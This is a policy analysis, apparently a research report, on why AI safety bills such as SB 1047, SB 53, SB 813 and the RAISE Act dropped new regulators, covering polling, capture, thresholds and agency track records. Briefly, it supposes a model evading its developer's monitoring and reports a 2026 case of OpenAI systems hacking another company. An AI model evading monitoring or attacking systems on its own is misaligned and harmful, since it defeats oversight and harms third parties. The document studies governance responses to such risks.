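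There is little direct evidence that opponents feared a new agency would grow. Anthropic came close to saying this when it warned that the Division might follow its own political agenda. Supporters talked about permanence more openly. The Alliance for Secure AI defended SB 813's commission because a standing body could keep revising its standards, and a company might dislike the commission for the same reason. Companies do not seem to have minded regular funding, though. Illinois charges large developers every year for an existing agency's oversight, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that law.

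### Cost

Cost does not easily explain why California's legislature cut the Division. Developers' fees would have covered the Division's reasonable costs, whereas existing offices often rely on general funds. However, the legislature made the cut during its review of spending in 2024, when the state had a large budget deficit.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have had an existing office, California's Department of Justice, review incident reports. An analysis by the California Legislature estimated that this would cost the general fund about $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year for eight positions and outside consultants. After SB 53 passed, the department asked for $4.3 million to carry out new laws, including this one, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

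A legislator who cared only about the general fund might therefore have preferred the Division, once developers began paying fees.

The cost explanation fits SB 813 best. Its commission could no longer charge fees, so the state would have had to pay for it. But the Assembly Appropriations Committee left the commission in the bill, and McNerney removed it later.

Cost probably gave opponents more of an opportunity to remove an agency than a motive. A bill's cost can send it to a suspense file hearing, where legislators can change it without giving reasons. This suits those who object to the agency on other grounds.

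### Capture by large companies

Capture means that an industry controls its own regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often begins this way, because companies seek rules that can keep out competitors. A few companies gain a great deal, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. If Stigler's theory applied here, the largest AI developers would want a dedicated regulator, and startups, their investors and open-source programmers would oppose it.

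The 2023 hearing, where the head of OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, fits the theory. Some of the opposition to SB 1047 also fits. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill on behalf of startups, and Chamber of Progress opposed it because it thought the bill would entrench the largest developers.

But the largest developers did not behave as the theory predicts. OpenAI never endorsed SB 1047, even in its early form with a dedicated regulator, and Anthropic asked the legislature to remove the Division. Perhaps the companies wanted only a regulator they could shape, and could not have shaped a California agency under a sceptical legislature. That explanation would reconcile the theory with what they did, but it would also make the theory compatible with almost any behaviour.

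Fear of regulatory capture is also a poor reason to switch to an existing office. People worried about capture should ask for conflict-of-interest rules, longer terms and a ban on officials moving to companies they regulated. After the Division was removed, Lofgren and Eshoo still feared that a few large companies would influence the regulatory process. Some people sincerely worried about capture, but that worry does not explain why new bodies were removed from bills while their duties stayed.

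Stigler's theory may explain the content of these laws better than the choice of overseer. Illinois's auditors check a company against a framework it wrote, and the largest developers supported the law. Those developers can afford the audits more easily than a smaller rival that grows large enough for the law to cover it.

### Leaving it to Washington

Many opponents of state bills said that AI safety was a federal matter. If that was their real objection, they should have opposed new duties for existing state offices as much as new state agencies, and welcomed a federal regulator.

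New agencies drew opposition, but so did bills that did not create one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that California's SB 1047 would duplicate federal work, and it kept objecting after the proposed Frontier Model Division was removed from the bill. The White House opposed Utah's bill, which would have used an existing office.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, wants Congress to override some state AI laws, especially those on large frontier developers. Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* also endorses the White House's advice to Congress against creating a new rulemaking body, and rejects a 291-page federal bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as "regulate-first". *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, presents the same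 White House advice as a way to prevent "regulatory proliferation" and contrasts it with New York's new office.

These groups object to new regulators at every level of government. This is better evidence of opposition to new agencies themselves than anything in the California letters, although the White House and R Street also want fewer rules.

Politicians also care where an agency sits because that affects who will control it. According to *Agency Design and Political Control*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, the standard answer is that elected officials keep an agency accountable by choosing its structure and procedures. The political scientist David Lewis studied when Congress instead puts an agency outside the president's control, for example by creating a commission whose members serve fixed terms. He expected this when members of Congress distrust the president and have enough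 votes to act on it.

Lewis's argument helps explain some of the designs. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body in 2023. In 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, co-sponsored a bill giving the work to an official whom President Trump's Commerce Secretary would appoint. Democrats had reason to distrust that arrangement, but Republicans controlled Congress, so the bill needed their votes. Democrats are about to control both chambers, so Lewis's theory predicts more proposals for independent agencies, though Trump could veto any that pass.

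The theory also fits New York, where Hochul accepted a new office in a department whose head answers to her. But it is about politicians, and does little to explain why companies would object to one office more than another.

### An easy target in a campaign

A new agency is easier to attack than a duty of "reasonable care" because people know what an agency is and many distrust bureaucrats. In August 2024, the firm Bold Decision polled 1,005 likely California voters online about SB 1047. The memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the questions but does not name a client.

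The main question stated that the bill would create "a new California state regulatory agency" to determine how AI models could be developed, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats," and that some people thought companies would leave and take jobs with them. Given only this information, 46% of respondents opposed the proposal, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral.

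The poll's description was misleading, since the Division could not give orders and the bill's $100 million floor exempted small startups that trained their own models. According to *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, CalChamber promoted the results just before the final floor votes. By then, Wiener had removed the Division that the poll described, although the Board remained in the bill.

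Whoever wrote the poll question thought the agency was worth mentioning first, but the question also mentioned fines and lost jobs, so the results cannot show how much the agency influenced the answers. The agency was a minor theme in CalChamber's own arguments that month. After the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* instead attacked the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies."

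A new body is also easier to concede than most provisions. Wiener could delete the Division, announce that he had listened to critics and keep most of the duties by assigning them to other offices. McNerney could do much the same with the commission. Deleting a safety duty would have meant giving up more of what they wanted. A legislator might therefore drop a new body early even if few opponents cared much about it, which could explain why bodies disappear from bills more often than duties do. This is an inference from how the bills changed, since neither senator has described his bargaining in these terms.

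### What voters thought

Polls suggest that the resistance came from organised groups rather than the public. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which says it does not take policy positions, briefs people and presents arguments on both sides before asking for their view. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) and *Common Ground 2026* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) report its results on a federal agency.

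The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight of AI, asked Californians about the Division twice, in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) and in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*. Its national poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), included a question about a federal testing office.

| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
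| Kull and colleagues, February 2024 | 3,610 registered US voters | A new federal agency for AI | 74% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | 1,000 Californians | A Frontier Model Division "to oversee developer compliance" | 53% support, 13% oppose, 34% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2024 | 1,000 California voters | Whether the Division should stay in SB 1047 | 56% keep it, 16% remove it |
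| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 likely California voters | SB 1047, introduced as creating a state agency | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 2,509 US adults | A new federal agency for AI | 80% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Authorising a federal AI testing office | 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans support it |

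In the Maryland results, the agency had at least as much support as the duties. In 2024, 74% favoured the agency and 72% favoured making companies tell the government how they trained their AI. In 2026, 80% favoured the agency, compared with 78% for compulsory tests and 74% for government audits of AI programs that make important decisions. Republican support for the agency rose from 68% to 79%, though the first poll covered registered voters and the second all adults. In 2026 surveys of 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, 75% to 83% favoured the agency.

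The agency described in the 2024 poll question had fairly limited powers. It would have monitored AI, defined best practices, recommended regulations to Congress and the executive branch, and enforced those that were adopted. It would not have written its own rules or licensed anyone, so the poll did not measure opinion on the powers that companies feared most.

The Division polled worse than SB 1047's duties. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute tested support for eight parts of the bill, and the Division had the lowest support (53%) and the highest opposition (13%). Only 36% of Republicans supported it. Among all respondents, 74% supported safety measures for advanced models, and much of the gap between that figure and the Division's 53% came from people who were unsure. A public computing platform, the other institution on the list, had 54% support, with 35% unsure. People may find it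 harder to judge an unfamiliar public body than a rule that companies must test their products.

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, helps separate dislike of bureaucracy from fear of official power. It asked about compulsory testing of AI that makes important decisions and presented five arguments against it. The argument that the tests would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power" to insert their own bias convinced 69% of respondents, the most of the five. The fewest, 59%, were convinced that the market would solve the problem without "a whole pre-testing bureaucracy". After considering the arguments, 79% still favoured the tests. Many voters evidently share the companies' fear of official discretion, but most do not think it outweighs the case for oversight.

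None of these polls is ideal. The Maryland and AI Policy Institute samples came from online panels that people choose to join, and a short briefing is very different from a campaign with advertisements. Wording also had a large effect. When the AI Policy Institute's director wrote the questions with an economist who opposed SB 1047, more than six in ten voters still supported the bill, according to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. That result is much closer to the institute's own results than to Bold Decision's.

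Voters were less certain about who should be in charge. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 US citizens whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. Of these, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% were unsure. In a Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A campaign against a particular agency could probably win over some people with such unsettled views, but it would be creating new opposition.

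### Which explanation holds up

Duties given to existing offices also drew opposition, so the heading's question is partly mistaken. Technology lobbyists fought the version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, which created no new body. CalChamber and TechNet opposed California's SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after legislators had removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, for reasons unrelated to the Division. Proposals that relied on existing offices mostly succeeded when the duties were mild, and the same lobbyists would probably have fought a new licensing power in any office.

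New York is the main evidence that legislators can pass a bill that creates a new body. But the office appeared in the last days of negotiation, so companies had little time to organise against it, and it came with lighter duties and lower penalties. The case therefore does not show that companies would have accepted the office if the sponsors had proposed it in June.

Fear of open-ended powers is probably the main cause, with a likelihood of perhaps three in four. It explains the most cases, accounting for the removal of an existing office's rulemaking power from SB 53, the continued opposition to SB 1047, the narrow powers of New York's office and the industry support in Illinois. Most of the remaining doubt is because there were few bills and companies may have given different reasons when they lobbied in private.

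Opposition to new bodies in themselves was probably a real but weaker factor. The White House and R Street oppose new federal rulemaking bodies on principle, and CalChamber directly attacked both of California's proposed bodies. Bargaining is also a plausible explanation, and it is compatible with the others because a sponsor can drop a proposed body and keep the duties.

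## What is gained or lost when an existing office does the work?

An existing office has staff, a budget and contacts elsewhere in government, so it can start receiving reports soon after a law takes effect. The main loss is the powers that legislators drop when they move the work. Both versions of SB 1047 would have let an office change which models the bill covered, but SB 53 gives no office that power. There is little evidence on how well any of these bodies perform, because most have only just started.

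### A dangerous model just under the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the 10^26 threshold that SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all started from. In March 2027, researchers find that the model seriously helps people trying to make a biological weapon.

Under the July 2024 text of California's SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division could have issued a regulation lowering the threshold to, say, 8 × 10^25. The division would have had to issue a new regulation by January 1 each year, and nothing in the text stopped it from acting sooner. California's ordinary procedure for regulations requires at least 45 days for public comment and then a legal review of up to 30 working days. With time added for drafting and answering comments, the rule might have taken effect in autumn 2027.

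The bill's $100 million floor could still have kept the regulation from covering this model, depending on the price of cloud computing, which is unrelated to the risk of biological weapons. If 10^26 operations cost $120 million when training began, this model, which used 90% as many operations, cost $108 million and the Division could have covered it. If they cost $100 million, the model cost $90 million and no regulation could have covered it.

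The Division's instructions also fitted this case badly. It had to consider how much computing power went into "covered models" that looked likely to cause severe harm, but this model was not a covered model. The definition was meant to include the models posing "the greatest risk", so the company could have argued that larger models were more dangerous than its own. Neither point would have prevented the Division from including the model, because it also had to keep the definition in line with new technology and research.

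SB 1047 as passed gave the same job to the Government Operations Agency, with the same cost floor. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech compared this power to the Commerce Department's discretion to adjust the threshold in President Biden's order. The final text referred to "significant risk" instead of "the greatest risk", which would have made it easier to justify covering a model. But the Board of Frontier Models also had to approve the regulation, and because the bill set no deadline for its decision, a divided Board could have delayed the rule indefinitely.

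SB 53 sets the threshold in the statute, according to the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The Department of Technology can recommend a change in its yearly report, but the Legislature has to pass a bill to make it. Legislators could do so without waiting for the report, and a bill passed by the end of the 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, or immediately if two-thirds of each house agreed. If they waited for the report due by January 2028, the change would probably not take effect until January 2029.

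In SB 53's findings, legislators accepted that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the amendments that removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Without those amendments, some duties might have applied to this model from the start.

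The final RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), also fixes the threshold at 10^26. DIGIT can make rules, but it cannot use them to change the statute's definition of a frontier model. It could recommend a lower threshold in its first annual report in 2028, or tell legislators sooner.

DIGIT might still influence borderline cases. The act counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. DIGIT could probably make a rule on what belongs in that total, and a rule that included more computing might push the model over 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts computing in the same way but gives no office the power to make such a rule. Under either law, the model would become a frontier model without any official action if a developer added more than 10^25 operations of further training.

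| Design | Who could extend the law | How | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 text | Frontier Model Division | Regulation | Autumn 2027, if the model cost over $100 million |
| SB 1047 as passed | Government Operations Agency | Regulation approved by the Board | Autumn 2027 or later, with the same cost condition |
| SB 53 | Legislature and governor | New statute | January 2028, or sooner with a two-thirds vote |
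| RAISE Act | Legislature and governor | New statute | Whenever they agree on a bill |

SB 1047 would also have restricted covered developers more than SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. Under both versions of the bill, a developer could not have offered a covered model to the public if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the developer if the threat was imminent. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer of such a model could keep selling it, but would have to report critical safety incidents and issue a transparency report when it next released a substantially modified version.

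The European Union's threshold of 10^25 would have covered the model from the beginning. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could only raise that bill's thresholds, so could not have extended it to cover the model. In this example, the power to make rules matters more than whether the office is new, because an existing agency could have done almost everything the Division could.

### The case for a dedicated body

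A dedicated body can compare everything that developers send to the state. The Division would have had developers' plans, certifications and incident reports in one place, and the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have passed it employees' complaints. It would have had to review its guidance every two years in light of the certifications.

SB 53 sends similar information to different offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, while the Attorney General receives whistleblower reports. Suppose an employee tells the Attorney General that a company's latest model has been evading its monitoring, while the company's quarterly summary describes the model as low-risk. Either office may share its reports with other state agencies, but neither has to, so the contradiction could go unnoticed. The Department of Technology, which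 advises on who the law should cover, is not guaranteed access to either office's reports.

New York avoids most of this problem because DIGIT receives both the incident reports and the internal summaries, and also recommends changes to the law. Illinois also gives both kinds of report to one agency, but that agency existed before the law. An existing office can therefore compare reports well enough if the legislature requires them all to go there.

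A dedicated team may also find it easier to attract technical specialists. Senator Blumenthal warned in 2023 that companies would outmanoeuvre an agency without scientific expertise, though an office that only checks whether a form has arrived does not need much. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the safety unit of the European Union's AI Office recruited people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such researchers might be less interested in one or two posts in an emergency office, though this is a guess.

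The Alliance for Secure AI argued for SB 813's commission on the grounds of continuity, but how long a new body lasts depends on its legal basis. The members of SB 1047's Board could have lost their seats at any time, whereas the Attorney General's office will exist whatever happens to AI policy.

### The case for existing offices

Anthropic complained in 2024 that the Division had no experience of frontier models. That complaint is strongest for the first few years, when the Division would have had to recruit staff while preparing its first regulation. Existing offices have no more experience of AI, but they already know how to run a public comment period, protect confidential files and bring a case.

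Dedicated bodies can also be too narrow. A report about AI may describe a cyberattack, which other officials know how to handle. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and the State Threat Assessment System, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). If an AI agent attacked a water company and the developer reported it to Cal OES, the office would already employ people who deal with such attacks.

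The Division would have duplicated some of this work. SB 1047 required it to issue guidance on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. Cal OES was better placed to write that guidance.

CalChamber objected that the seven people on SB 813's commission could not master every field that uses AI. A narrow remit would meet that objection, but a body with one may miss dangers from smaller or more specialised models, which was the concern behind Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

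Large developers also face duplicate reporting, because they will have to send summaries of internal risks to both Cal OES and DIGIT, and the two offices do not have to coordinate. This has little to do with whether the offices are new, since companies would still have to send the summaries twice if California replaced Cal OES with a dedicated regulator.

A governor can also redirect an existing agency without waiting for a statute. Newsom did so in September 2026 with an order that, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He could do this in days because the agencies already existed. But an order cannot give an agency new powers over private companies, and the next governor can withdraw it.

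### What Cal OES has built so far

Cal OES has built a secure online portal where developers can file incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and where the public can report incidents. The office's public description of the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains the law but doesn't give results or the number of reports received, so people outside government can't tell how well the system works.

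Much of this silence is due to the law. The first yearly report on incidents is not due until 2027, and developers' own reports are exempt from California's public records law. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether Cal OES is studying those reports carefully or barely reading them.

Cal OES's resources for its SB 53 work are also unclear. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions, but most of the money was for grants and special programmes, and no separate figure for SB 53 is readily available. An earlier estimate was that the Department of Justice would need eight positions to review incident reports, which would be about 0.4% of Cal OES's staff.

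The best-known test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when AI systems developed by OpenAI hacked another company. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener thought this was a mistake. The attack fell outside the law's narrow list of reportable incidents, so a dedicated regulator applying the same definitions would have had no more right to a report than Cal OES did.

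SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model acting on its own without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whichever office received the report. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

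If the first yearly report lists few or no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether few serious incidents occurred or companies had many that the law did not require them to report. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold too, but few companies are likely to report bad news voluntarily.

California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Cuéllar, one of the leaders of Newsom's working group. But other states will learn little from the choices that Cal OES makes in confidence.

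### The EU AI Office

The European Commission launched its AI Office in 2024 inside an existing department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The office is only partly a regulator. The Commission lists six units, including one for robotics, one for health and one for "AI for Societal Good". Two others, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety, do most of the work that the Division would have done.

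The European Commission's AI Office has hired slowly but steadily. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year. It still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. In 2026, before its enforcement powers began, it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The total was about 20 fewer than the 2025 plan implied.

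The European Commission has since introduced Professor Abate, an expert on verifying and controlling AI systems, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The description of his work suggests that he fills the adviser's post. If so, the Commission announced him about 20 months after the closing date.

On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must now answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Its two enforcement units together had 71 people around that time and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

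The EU AI Office may have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has four times as many people working on AI safety as the ten or so California might plausibly have hired for the Division at first, but it also has far stronger powers and covers 27 countries.

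There are few results to judge yet. Forkast, a news site that mixes reporting with speculative analysis, wrote that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 29 and had issued no fines after 32 days. Even if this is accurate, a month without fines does not show that the office is weak, because a regulator has to gather evidence before it can penalise anyone.

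### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, a specialised body, has evaluated frontier models without enforcement powers. In 2024 it worked with the UK's institute to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both institutes published their findings. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cal OES has published nothing comparable, though nobody has asked it to test models.

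CAISI could test the American models because their developers agreed to it, and it could test DeepSeek's because anyone can download them. The EU office can now demand access to a model, but CAISI cannot. CAISI has only about $15 million a year in funding, and no current figure for its staff is readily available. Its changes of director in 2026 also suggest that a specialised body is not necessarily stable. Its published tests show technical skill but are little evidence of how it would perform as a regulator.

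### How long a new California regulator takes

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the closest precedent for a new state technology regulator. Voters created it in November 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which guaranteed it $10 million a year. State leaders named its five board members in March 2021, and its first executive director started that October, 11 months after the vote.

The agency's first regulations took effect in March 2023, about nine months after the measure's deadline. CalChamber sued and persuaded a court to delay enforcement of the new rules for a year, but an appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024. That November the agency announced its first penalties, against two data brokers that had failed to register. Its first penalty under the privacy law itself was $632,500 against the carmaker Honda in March 2025.

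This does not seem slow compared with an existing office. California's Attorney General was responsible for writing the rules for the state's earlier privacy law, passed in June 2018, and for enforcing it.

| Step | Attorney General, under the 2018 law | New privacy agency, under the 2020 measure |
|---|---|---|
| First regulations in force | August 2020, after about 26 months | March 2023, after about 29 months |
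| First announced penalty under the privacy law | August 2022 (Sephora, $1.2 million), after about 50 months | March 2025 (Honda), after about 52 months |

The new agency was only two or three months slower at each step, even though it had to hire everyone first. It had some advantage because it could build on the Attorney General's existing regulations. But the Attorney General had many other laws to enforce, and could send companies private warnings that do not appear in the table. One pair of cases cannot settle the question, but it suggests that new laws take years to enforce whoever is in charge.

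SB 1047 would have given the Frontier Model Division about 27 months from Newsom's signature to issue its first regulation. At the privacy agency's pace, the Division would have finished in early 2027, a month or two late. The threshold in the bill would have stayed in force until then. The Division might have taken longer, because AI specialists are expensive and it had no guaranteed budget.

Newsom's May 2027 deadline for SB 813's criteria gives the Government Operations Agency a tighter schedule of eight months from signing. Criteria for private firms that volunteer as verifiers should be easier to write than binding rules for developers, so meeting the deadline would be only modest evidence that existing agencies work faster.
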